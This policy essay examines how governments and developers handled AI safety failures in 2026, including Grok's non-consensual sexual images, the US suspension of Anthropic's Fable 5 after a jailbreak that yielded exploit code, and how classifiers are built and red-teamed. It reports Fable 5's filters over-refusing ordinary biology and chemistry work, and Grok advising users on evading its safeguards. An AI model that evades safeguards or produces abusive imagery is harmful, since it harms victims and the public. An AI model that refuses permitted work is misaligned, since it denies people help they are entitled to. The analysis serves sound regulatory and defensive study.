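The fullest record of governments trying to change a generative model concerns sexual images. In late December 2025, Grok, a chatbot developed by Elon Musk's company xAI, got an "edit image" button on X, the social network Musk also owned. Some people used the button to partly or completely undress women and children in photographs, TRT World reports. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* cites an analysis that found up to 6,700 sexualised images an hour during one day. The Center for Countering Digital Hate later estimated that Grok had posted about 3 million sexualised images on X within days, including some 23,000 of children, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026).

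An early admission of "lapses in safeguards" came from the chatbot's own account. This is weak evidence of what xAI's engineers were doing, because a chatbot generates statements about repairs the same way it generates any other answer.

#### Who acted

French ministers reported the images to prosecutors and to the country's media regulator. In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom contacted X on January 5, 2026, gave it four days to explain itself and opened a formal investigation on January 12. According to *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026), if Ofcom finds a breach of the Online Safety Act, it can require X to take specific steps and can fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the worst cases, it can ask a court to have the site blocked.

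California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on January 16. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) cites state civil and criminal law and an unfair competition statute. Bonta demanded that xAI stop creating sexual images of children and of adults who hadn't consented, and confirm within five days what it was doing about them, but he didn't specify how xAI should stop. The letter was not a court order, so its force came from the threat of a lawsuit.

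Ten days later the European Commission opened its own investigation under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, according to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) puts the maximum fine under the DSA at 6% of global revenue.

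Britain's Online Safety Act has a large gap. Ofcom (2026) explained on February 3 that it could investigate images people shared on X, but not the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app. The Act covers what users share with each other or find through a search service, along with pornography that children might see. Ofcom's power to investigate a picture could therefore depend on where the user asked Grok to make it. The Act also wouldn't cover bomb-making instructions that a chatbot wrote in a private conversation without searching the web. On the same day, Britain's privacy regulator started an inquiry into how xAI developed Grok and how people used it, because data protection law applies to both.

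#### What xAI changed

At first X limited image editing to paying users, which restricted access but didn't stop the output. In mid-January it announced a block on all users editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. It also said it would stop Grok on X from generating such pictures in countries where they are illegal. Storey points out in *Ofcom welcomes Grok changes but confirms investigation into Musk's AI will continue* that people might get round a country-based block with a VPN, which hides a user's location. X described the editing block only as "technological measures", so outsiders couldn't tell whether xAI had retrained the model or added a filter.

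Several governments reacted before anyone had published a test of the changes. Ofcom called the changes "a welcome development", though it kept its investigation open. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on Grok. The Commission said only that it would assess the changes carefully.

#### What the retests found

Reuters then ran the kind of test a regulator might have run. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* describes how nine reporters gave Grok clothed photos of themselves and each other and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. In the first round, on January 14–16, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%). In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporter had warned that the person was vulnerable, and in 17, the reporter had warned that the picture would be used to degrade them. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or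 nearly the same requests every time.

A second round, on January 27–28, produced sexualised images in 29 of 43 cases (67%). Reuters couldn't say whether xAI had changed anything between the rounds. The drop is weak evidence of improvement, because a standard two-proportion test puts the chance of a gap that large at about one in ten even if nothing had changed. The block may not yet have reached everyone during the first round, which fell in the week of X's announcement, but that can't explain the second round's results almost two weeks later.

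The reporters established in their retest that a user could still get sexualised pictures of someone who had not agreed to them, and that rival products could refuse such requests. The retest does not show that X's changes did nothing, because Grok's public account had stopped producing the earlier flood of images, which was the most visible part of the harm. The reporters also didn't ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so they didn't test whether Grok would make the images that American law treats most severely.

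Later reports found similar problems. *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) covers a think tank's finding that most of the user-generated Grok content it examined in mid-January showed nudity or sexual activity. That finding alone doesn't establish how many images showed real people without their consent. In June, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that explicit material was still on the platform.

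#### The Dutch court order

A court, not a regulator, issued the first binding European order against an AI image generator over sexual abuse images. *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that fights online sexual abuse, sued alongside a victims' fund because it thought regulators were too slow. The Amsterdam District Court ruled in their favour on March 26, 2026, partly because it had justified doubts that the companies' measures worked.

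According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary of the terms, the companies may not generate or distribute images that undress Dutch residents without their explicit consent, or produce sexual abuse material of children in the Netherlands. X may not offer Grok on its platform while people can exploit it to make illegal images. Both companies must confirm in writing to Offlimits how they have complied. The penalty for failing to comply is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million.

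This order requires a result and is backed by a restriction on access. Like other result orders, it is hard to satisfy if read literally, because one successful jailbreak would show that people can still exploit Grok. The companies also prove compliance with their own statement, without an independent test. And since the penalty reaches its cap after 100 days, a rich company could decide to pay it and carry on.

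The order's geographical reach is also uncertain. Offlimits argues that it applies worldwide in practice, because Grok doesn't check where the people in the photos live. This is the winning side's reading, but it is sensible unless xAI finds a way to recognise Dutch residents.

#### Where the cases stand

Ofcom had still not reached a decision when it updated *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) on October 14. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, notes that Ofcom had announced its own audit of Grok on X for February and March, using accounts and devices it controlled. Ofcom found that some accounts could see pornography without proving their age, a problem separate from the Grok reports. When Ofcom told X about this, X fixed it immediately, without an order or a fine, and Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content.

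On November 23, Oregon and Virginia sued X, xAI (by then called SpaceX Super Intelligence) and their parent company SpaceX. *Two states sue SpaceX over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes* (Chen, 2026) reports that the claims rest on state consumer protection law. The states want injunctions, civil penalties and the return of illegal profits. They allege that Grok can still make sexually explicit deepfakes and advises users on how to get around its safeguards. No court has tested these claims yet.

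The Commission's investigation was also still open on December 3, the week an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) argues that X should have covered Grok in its annual risk reports, none of which mentioned it, and that one report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also questions whether Europe needed another rule when it had not yet enforced the ones it had. The slow pace of the Grok case supports that doubt, but that case is about risks on X's platform. The new ban covers the tools themselves, so it may also reach images that a user makes privately and never posts.

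## How serious a failure must be: the US order against Claude Fable 5

European regulators spent most of 2026 investigating Grok's sexual images, which anyone on X could see. In June, the US government forced two Anthropic models off the market within hours because of one jailbreak that very few people had seen. Probably every current model can be jailbroken somehow, so a regulator that withdrew every model with a known weakness would soon withdraw them all. Regulators need a way to tell which failures are serious enough to justify an order.

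### The order and the repair

Anthropic released Fable 5 and the less guarded Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that earlier attacks on Fable 5's safeguards, some by the US and British governments, took thousands of hours and produced no universal jailbreak. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* reports, citing unnamed people, that agencies within the Commerce Department had approved the launch.

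Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. An unnamed person told the newspaper that Amazon took its findings to Anthropic first. Other unnamed sources said that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the issue with US officials on Friday, June 12. Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

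Anthropic says the Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It barred foreign nationals from both models, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Gold's *AI regulation is a mess, and Anthropic is caught in the crosshairs* reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. The Irish Times gives the same figure, but each report relies on someone close to the company, possibly the same person.

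On June 26 the government restored access to Mythos 5 for some vetted users, more than 100 American companies and federal agencies according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Mythos 5, the less guarded model, therefore returned first, while the public waited for a new classifier on Fable 5. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back on July 1. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed in exchange to detect and address security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). None of these commitments is specific to the jailbreak that caused the order.

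### Two accounts of the same jailbreak

The government published almost no reasons for the order beyond national security. The fullest version of its case comes from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, as reported in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, that Anthropic refused, and that the jailbreak allowed "operability of a cyber weapon". A Politico report cited by Bove supports part of this account, saying that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. The Next Web also mentions a possible fear that a China-linked group would use the jailbreak to reach Mythos, but only anonymous sources support this.

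Anthropic replied that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the older and much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. These results come only from Anthropic, but anyone with Amazon's report could check them because the other models are available. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, said he had seen the research and that it contained valid findings but no unique capabilities. Anthropic seems to be right about what this jailbreak exposed, based on the public evidence.

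A better argument for the order concerns the other requests that the safeguards were supposed to stop. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that Anthropic itself had judged the model too dangerous to release publicly without safeguards. The public's safety therefore depended on those safeguards, and any successful jailbreak is a reason to trust them less.

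The seriousness of the jailbreak depends on which requests got through. Anthropic says that Amazon's technique worked only on requests in the safety margin, which are probably harmless but which its classifiers block as a precaution. If that is true, the jailbreak was only weak evidence that an attacker could get help with something worse. Officials had little time to check this before they acted, though they could have asked for a comparison with weaker models.

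Most of the evidence about the repair also comes from Anthropic. Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding requests, and that the answers that still get through lack the detail an attacker would need. The 99% figure covers only that technique. Anthropic also says that CAISI, after its tests, agreed that the old and new safeguards were both "extraordinarily strong". Outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's account of what CAISI said. The Center for AI Safety mentions reports that, days before the order, officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. If CAISI did call the old safeguards extraordinarily strong, the order becomes harder to defend, because CAISI belongs to the department that issued it.

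### The case for acting first

A jailbreak can spread online in minutes, while security experts told The Irish Times that fixing one like this would take weeks. A regulator that has to hold a hearing first may be too late. Suppose p is the chance that somebody uses the jailbreak for an attack before the fix is ready, H is the extra harm compared with what the attacker could do using other tools, and C is the harm from taking the model away from everyone else in the meantime. A suspension is worthwhile if

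p × H > C

On the first day, officials may know very little about p or H. If H could be very large, suspending a model for a few days on little evidence is reasonable. But C grows every day, and the evidence should improve, so an emergency order needs an early review. In June, C included the loss of a tool that defenders were using. Dozens of security researchers, entrepreneurs and executives signed an open letter arguing that taking the best models from defenders without a good reason was dangerous. If weaker models could do everything the jailbreak exposed, H was close to zero and no value of p could justify the order on those grounds.

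Few critics denied that the government needs some power to act quickly. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University, wrote that national security demands such discretion, but that she was struck by "the absence of any meaningful process". Anthropic has also said that governments should be able to block unsafe models, through a process set out in statute.

### Notice, procedure and equal treatment

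Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details about the danger and that the company had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. Without those details, a company can't easily contest the finding or know what would count as a repair. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, argued that a functioning administration would have asked for more tests or safeguards before the release, Japan Today reports. Sacks claims that officials did ask for a fix. If Anthropic refused a reasonable request, its complaint about notice is weaker, but a request to "fix it or withdraw it" is hard to judge without written evidence.

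The government's choice of export law caused further problems. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The Commerce Department sent an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence to export something. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

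It isn't clear that the law allows the order. Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that it cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia and China, yet covered foreign nationals from everywhere. Export law also treats the "release" of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. A release normally means handing over something like source code, but a Fable 5 user receives answers, not the model's weights. Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy a model's abilities by training another model on enough of its answers. Rozenshtein, a law professor, finds the legal basis plausible, but he points out that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted existing law covered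 it. HSF Kramer (2026) notes that Anthropic cooperated instead of going to court. Another company filed a lawsuit on June 23 challenging Commerce's reading of the law.

Even if the order was lawful, it was a poor way to deal with a faulty safeguard. Read literally, it let any American criminal keep using the jailbreak but stopped allied governments from using the models for cyberdefence. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called export control "very poorly suited" to the purpose because of that second effect. Rozenshtein adds that controls on the weights could keep some of the researchers needed for the repair from working on the model.

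The order also did not cover OpenAI's models, although Anthropic said GPT-5.5 could find the same vulnerabilities without a jailbreak. Jassy had reportedly raised concerns about advanced models in general, not Anthropic's in particular. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. The administration said the order was unrelated to that dispute. Hegseth's comments don't establish what motivated the Commerce Department, which may simply have acted on the one report it had. But if several products have the same weakness, withdrawing only one protects few people, because attackers can switch to another.

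Just Security suggests that Commerce publish guidance on what threat it was addressing, what a company must do to end the restrictions, and whether other models might face them. Such guidance would not have delayed the order much, and it would have let rival developers check their own models for the same flaw.

### Scoring a jailbreak

When the controls ended, Anthropic said that the industry had no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. The company proposed four criteria, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares this approach to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws.

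A later draft from Anthropic turns the criteria into a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The assessor scores the jailbreak on each criterion and adds up the scores to get a provisional level. The assessor can then raise the level but not lower it, for instance if nobody can fix the flaw soon or if it becomes worse when combined with another flaw. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets CJS-0 without further scoring.

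The scale covers only cyberattacks, but its criteria are easy to apply to explosives. Suppose one jailbreak gets a chatbot to explain why a compound is unstable, as any chemistry textbook would. Another uses a single prompt to get the chatbot to give working procedures for many kinds of bomb and answer follow-up questions about failed attempts.

| Criterion | Textbook leak | Universal jailbreak |
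|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Zero, so scoring stops | High for a beginner, low for an expert |
| Breadth: on how many different tasks does it work? | One | Nearly all requests about explosives |
| Ease of weaponization: how little effort does it take to turn the jailbreak into an attack? | Not scored | Easy at the keyboard, harder in a workshop |
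| Discoverability: how easily can an attacker get hold of it? | Not scored | Low while one trusted tester knows it, highest once it is public |
| Likely level | CJS-0 | CJS-3 or CJS-4 |

The textbook leak may be a safeguard failure, but it gives a regulator no reason to restrict the model.

The universal jailbreak is hard to score because two of the criteria suit hacking better than explosives. To get the top score for capability gain, a jailbreak has to produce expert-level work or greatly speed up the work of experts. That makes sense for hacking, where skilled attackers can do enormous damage. With explosives, the main worry is an amateur who could not otherwise build a working device, so a regulator should measure the gain for beginners. "Ease of weaponization" also needs changing, because Anthropic uses it to mean mainly skill with language models. An attacker can run code from a chatbot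 straight away, but somebody with bomb-making instructions still has to obtain and assemble the materials.

The universal jailbreak gets the lowest discoverability score if a tester reports it privately, but that score can rise to the highest the next morning if somebody posts it on a forum, even though the model hasn't changed. Regulators therefore have a reason to demand a repair while the jailbreak is still secret.

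Capability gain can also change, because it is measured against the tools available at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in very widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before then would have been serious, but it would score zero today because every scanner can detect the flaw.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would also score zero. That suits Anthropic, which wrote the rule just after arguing that the same fact made the government's order unjustified. Sacks would presumably score the jailbreak much higher. The criteria can't settle the dispute, but they narrow it to whether other available models could do the same work, which an independent tester could probably find out in a few days.

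### What the criteria leave out

If every major chatbot had a jailbreak for bomb-making instructions, a comparison with other AI models would let each developer claim that its own product added nothing. Every chatbot would score zero when the danger to the public was greatest. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill from July, avoids this. Like California's SB 53, it excludes information only if a source other than an AI model also offers it, so a developer can't use another chatbot's failure to excuse its own. This comparison is better for explosives, and it would still exclude the textbook leak.

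The criteria also have no separate score for the size of the harm, although the top score for capability gain requires severe consequences. A jailbreak that helps people make pipe bombs could therefore get the same score as one that helps them attack a power grid, if both are broad, easy to use and well known. The criteria don't measure the burden of the remedy either, which is C in the inequality above. A regulator needs to consider it because the same jailbreak might justify a new filter that inconveniences a few users but not a suspension that affects hundreds of millions.

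The severity score also leaves out the developer's conduct. Anthropic promises to start work on temporary fixes as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class, and it is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. An order is less necessary against a company that does this than against one that ignores warnings, even if their jailbreaks have the same score.

No equivalent exists yet for chemistry or biology. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* praises the openness of Anthropic's new programme for reporting Fable 5 jailbreaks but objects that it covers only cyber. Someone who found the universal explosives jailbreak would have to report it another way.

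### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could halt a model by itself.

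The Amazon jailbreak would almost certainly not have met this test. Even if Sacks's account is accurate, Commerce would have had to show that a catastrophe was imminent, and a report from a friendly tester is rarely enough evidence of that.

*Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by the blogger thezvi, collects reactions from people who read the text. Nathan Calvin, one of the bill's harshest critics, objected that Commerce would also have to show in detail that no alternative could prevent the disaster, and that the court would have to consider the harm to the developer and would not defer to Commerce's judgment. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the bill fairly reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He added that limiting emergency powers might make sense to someone who didn't trust the executive branch to use them responsibly.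 Anthropic had an obvious reason for that distrust after June, and it also had a commercial interest in being hard to shut down.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft bill in a statement that thezvi reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said the damage figures came from California law. He also said the power to halt a model needed protection against abuse, though the bar shouldn't be so high that nobody ever used it, and that the bill would not replace export controls. If so, the bill would leave in place the power Anthropic had most reason to fear, and the government could apparently still issue another order like the one in June. In reply, thezvi argued that some AI disasters can't be undone, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards.

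The FRONTIER Act is closer to that view. It uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion, so the main difference is who decides. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model without going to court. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem unless there was no time. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for ending it. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where Commerce would have to justify the order. After the hearing, the developer could go to court.

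These rules would have met most of the objections to the June order, though not the complaint about rivals. Anthropic (2026) had addressed that complaint in its June policy framework, which would hold models with equivalent capabilities to the same standards. The framework also suggested temporary restrictions that would lapse unless a court upheld them. This approach seems better than the October draft because it lets officials act quickly without giving them the final decision.

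Cimino has promised changes. According to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026), Anthropic will reconsider the risk thresholds and clarify its approach to blocking models. Sacks made the opposite objection, that the draft would cover too many companies and hurt start-ups.

A threshold of imminent catastrophe is far too high for ordering a repair, though it may be right for shutting a model down. The best time to fix a severe jailbreak is when only one honest tester knows about it, and at that point it may not be an imminent danger. The FRONTIER Act would partly address this by requiring the largest developers to hire independent evaluators. To get a licence, an evaluator would need a procedure for prescribing corrective action and checking that the developer has taken it.

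Neither bill would do much about the universal explosives jailbreak. The FRONTIER Act covers help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons, and Anthropic's draft covers fewer kinds. Neither list includes conventional bombs, although one killed 168 people at a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, more than three times the number in each bill's threshold.

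## Suppressing answers: refusal training and filters

Suppression stops a chatbot from giving an answer, such as how to build a bomb, although the underlying model may still hold the knowledge. For instance, anyone who gets past Fable 5.1's safeguards reaches the same model that Anthropic offers to vetted customers as Mythos 5.1. The two main methods are refusal training, which changes the model's weights, and classifiers, which do not.

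### Refusal training

Suppose testers find 200 prompts that get a chatbot to give bomb-making instructions. The developer could train the model to refuse them like this:

1. Collect the 200 prompts and the answers the model gave.
2. Write the response the model should have given to each.
3. Add harmless requests that look similar, such as a quarry engineer's question about a failed blast, with helpful answers.
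4. Train the model further on both sets, which is called fine-tuning.
5. Retest the model, including on prompts that the training did not use.

Fine-tuning uses the same measure of error as pre-training, −log p, except that p is now the probability the model gives to the wanted response. With natural logarithms, the error is 4.6 when the model gives the refusal a probability of 1%, and 0.01 when it gives 99%. Training can reduce this error without erasing the model's knowledge of chemistry, so the instructions may stay in the weights even though the model has become very unlikely to start giving them.

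The harmless requests are there because a model can easily learn to refuse too much. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to "kill a python process", which means stopping a program. When a developer strengthens refusals of harmful requests, the model may also start refusing innocent ones that contain the same alarming words.

Part of the trouble may come from how developers write refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates a typical refusal into a stock apology and a reason. After training on both parts, the small model Llama-3.1-8B refused to explain how to blow up a house, but it also refused an innocent question about balloons. After training on the reasons alone, it still refused the first question but answered the second. The researchers think the stock apology teaches the model to react to superficial cues. Rewriting the training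 responses takes little effort, so this is worth trying, though larger models may behave differently.

### Why refusals may not carry over to new attacks

Adversarial training repeats this loop. Testers attack the retrained model, and the developer adds their successful attacks to the training set and fine-tunes the model again. Each round should close the gaps that testers found in the previous one.

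The training set can only contain attacks that somebody has already thought of. The error, −log p, does not depend on why the 200 prompts are dangerous, so the model can reduce it by learning to recognize their wording or format. It may then treat a request with the same purpose but an unfamiliar form as ordinary.

In *onepot-Bench 0*, Wang, Tyrin and Boiko (2026) asked models how to make hundreds of molecules, from harmless compounds to explosives and illegal drugs. GPT-5.5 reliably refused to help with well-known controlled substances but was more willing to help with less familiar designer drugs, many of them close chemical relatives of the well-known ones. The researchers suspect that the model had memorised dangerous molecules instead of learning to judge danger. Refusal rates also depended on how the request identified the molecule, and the effect varied by model and class of substance.

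### Building a classifier

A classifier can cover attacks that refusal training misses, and a developer can replace it without retraining the main model. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the method Anthropic uses:

1. **Write the rules.** A "constitution" lists harmful and harmless categories in plain language. For chemical weapons, purifying restricted chemicals is harmful and explaining high-school chemistry is harmless.
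2. **Generate labelled examples.** A model without safeguards writes requests and answers for each category. Other programs translate them, paraphrase them and combine them with known jailbreaks.
3. **Train the classifier.** It learns to predict the labels, with a large extra pool of harmless material to reduce false positives.
4. **Set a threshold.** As the main model writes, the classifier keeps estimating the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. The threshold is the highest probability the developer will accept.
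5. **Block or redirect.** Above the threshold, the system stops the answer. Some products send the request to a weaker model instead.

To cover explosives, a developer could write new rules that prohibit instructions for making a device and permit questions about quarry safety, then generate examples and retrain the classifier. A regulator could also read the rules to check what the classifier is supposed to block, though not how well it does so.

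Sharma and colleagues tested an early version by inviting 405 people to attack it for rewards of up to $15,000. The attackers had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One apparent success came from a software error that let some text through after the classifier had flagged it.

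This early version refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so the researchers trained a new one. In an automated test on jailbreak attempts held out of its training, a Claude model with the new classifiers refused over 95%, compared with 14% for the model without them. The classifiers increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing required by 23.7%. The 3,000 hours of human attacks were on the earlier, stricter version, so they don't establish how well the new one would resist people. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bounty programme found one universal jailbreak.

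### The 2026 successor

Further testing found attacks in which the request and the answer each looked harmless when a classifier checked them separately. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore built a classifier that checks both together. It needed 50% more computing than the earlier design, so they added a first check that needed less computing.

That check is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model already computes while writing. If x is the list of those numbers, the probe computes σ(w·x + b), where w and b are learned in training and σ turns the result into a probability. The probe runs on every conversation and passes suspicious ones to the full classifier, and the final decision combines both scores. Because the probe doesn't refuse anything by itself, many false alarms are acceptable. Over a month of Claude Sonnet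 4.5 traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5%, and the whole system marked 0.05% for refusal.

Red teams tried to get each design to answer eight questions about the same kinds of weapons. A serious weakness here means an attack that got more than five of the questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Design | Serious weaknesses | Attempts | Computing cost compared with the first design | Ordinary traffic refused |
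|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The cost saving is very large and fairly easy to verify. The security gain is less certain because the red teams found so few weaknesses. If the final design were as weak as the second one, there would still be an almost 50% chance of finding at most one weakness in 198,000 independent attempts. Even if it were as weak as the oldest design, the chance would be about 12%.

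No one found a universal jailbreak for the final design in an estimated 1,736 hours. But expert attackers outside the bounty programme found some for the third design, using automated tools and substantial effort. A regulator shouldn't treat the final design as unbreakable, though it may well be the strongest of the four.

The average refusal rate also doesn't show which users are refused more often. Cunningham and colleagues noticed that the probe, used alone, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate classifiers did. If the rate is 0.05% across all users, it could be much higher among chemists.

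### The safety margin

Anthropic's classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The margin lets the classifiers block a harmful request even when it looks slightly safer than it is. It also limits the harm from minor jailbreaks, because a trick that gets an attacker slightly past the boundary unlocks only requests that were probably harmless anyway.

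A simple calculation explains why a developer might block harmless requests on purpose. Let q be the probability that a request is harmful, D the damage from answering a harmful request, and B the burden of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is worthwhile if

q × D > (1 − q) × B

which is the same as q > B / (B + D). If D is 10,000 times B, the developer should block any request with more than about a one-in-10,000 chance of being harmful. Nearly everything near that boundary will be harmless.

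The right margin therefore depends on the danger. D is smaller for explosives than for biological weapons, because a bomb can't spread as a pathogen can. B may be larger, since a quarry engineer who can't get a precise answer may be standing near unexploded material. Using the biological-weapons margin for explosives would probably block too much.

Anthropic has used two definitions of a false positive. Its August post on biology safeguards includes harmless requests blocked by the safety margin. The system card for Fable 5.1, published on September 1, counts only requests that the classifier wasn't intended to block. Under the narrower definition, a developer can widen the margin and still report fewer false positives, as the system card does for cybersecurity. An order that limits false positives should also count harmless requests blocked by the margin, because the user loses the answer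 either way.

### A hundred harmful requests in ten million

False positives are hard to avoid when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a chatbot gets 10 million requests, 100 of which are real attempts to get bomb-making instructions. Its classifier catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks only 0.5% of harmless ones. These numbers are invented, but they describe a very good classifier.

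| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful requests | 99 | 1 |
| 9,999,900 harmless requests | About 50,000 | About 9,950,000 |

Only about one blocked request in 500 is harmful. Raising the detection rate to 100% would barely change this, because it would add one true alarm to the 99. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.05% would help much more, leaving about 5,000 false alarms and making one blocked request in 51 harmful.

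A second check can do the same job. If another equally accurate classifier examined only the blocked requests and made independent errors, it would leave 98 true alarms and about 250 false ones. In practice, when one classifier misclassifies a request, the next is more likely to do so too. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and classifier agreed less closely than two separate classifiers did, which helps explain why the combination worked well.

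Even with 500 false alarms for each real attacker, a developer can reasonably send every flagged request to a weaker model. Closing an account or calling the police does too much harm to an innocent user to be done at that error rate, so a developer needs more evidence than one blocked request first.

### What Fable 5's filters cost its users

Fable 5's launch in June 2026 was an unusually public test of broad filters. Anthropic said the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, though they caught most biology and chemistry requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that even "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the older Claude Opus 4.8 when a reporter tried it. Soon afterwards the same question got a normal answer.

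A filter can make a product nearly useless for one profession without much effect on its average benchmark score. Vals AI, a testing company, gave Fable 5 the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists a score of 93.18%, with Opus 4.8, an older model, answering whatever Fable 5 refused. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Vals AI counted those refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56% and the model dropped from second place to 94th. Opus 4.8 had therefore supplied about 40% of the correct answers. On Vals AI's overall index, the same change lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

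Anthropic rewrote its biology classifier in August, which cut diverted requests by about 85%. For the rewrite, it described harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. It then checked that the retrained classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it didn't report how many harmful requests the classifier missed. A regulator would need that figure too, because a drop in false positives doesn't show that a filter still catches harmful requests.

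The change mostly helped people with everyday health and study questions. Professional biology was still largely off limits in September, when LatchBio, a company that makes biology benchmarks, tested Fable 5.1. The model answered only 7 of the 100 tasks on one of LatchBio's drug-development benchmarks. On benchmarks outside biosecurity, most refusals came after the model had started its analysis, so users could lose work. The refusal rate also depended on the software running the model, and on one benchmark it was 49.3% with one program and 16.8% with another. A refusal rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester names the whole setup.

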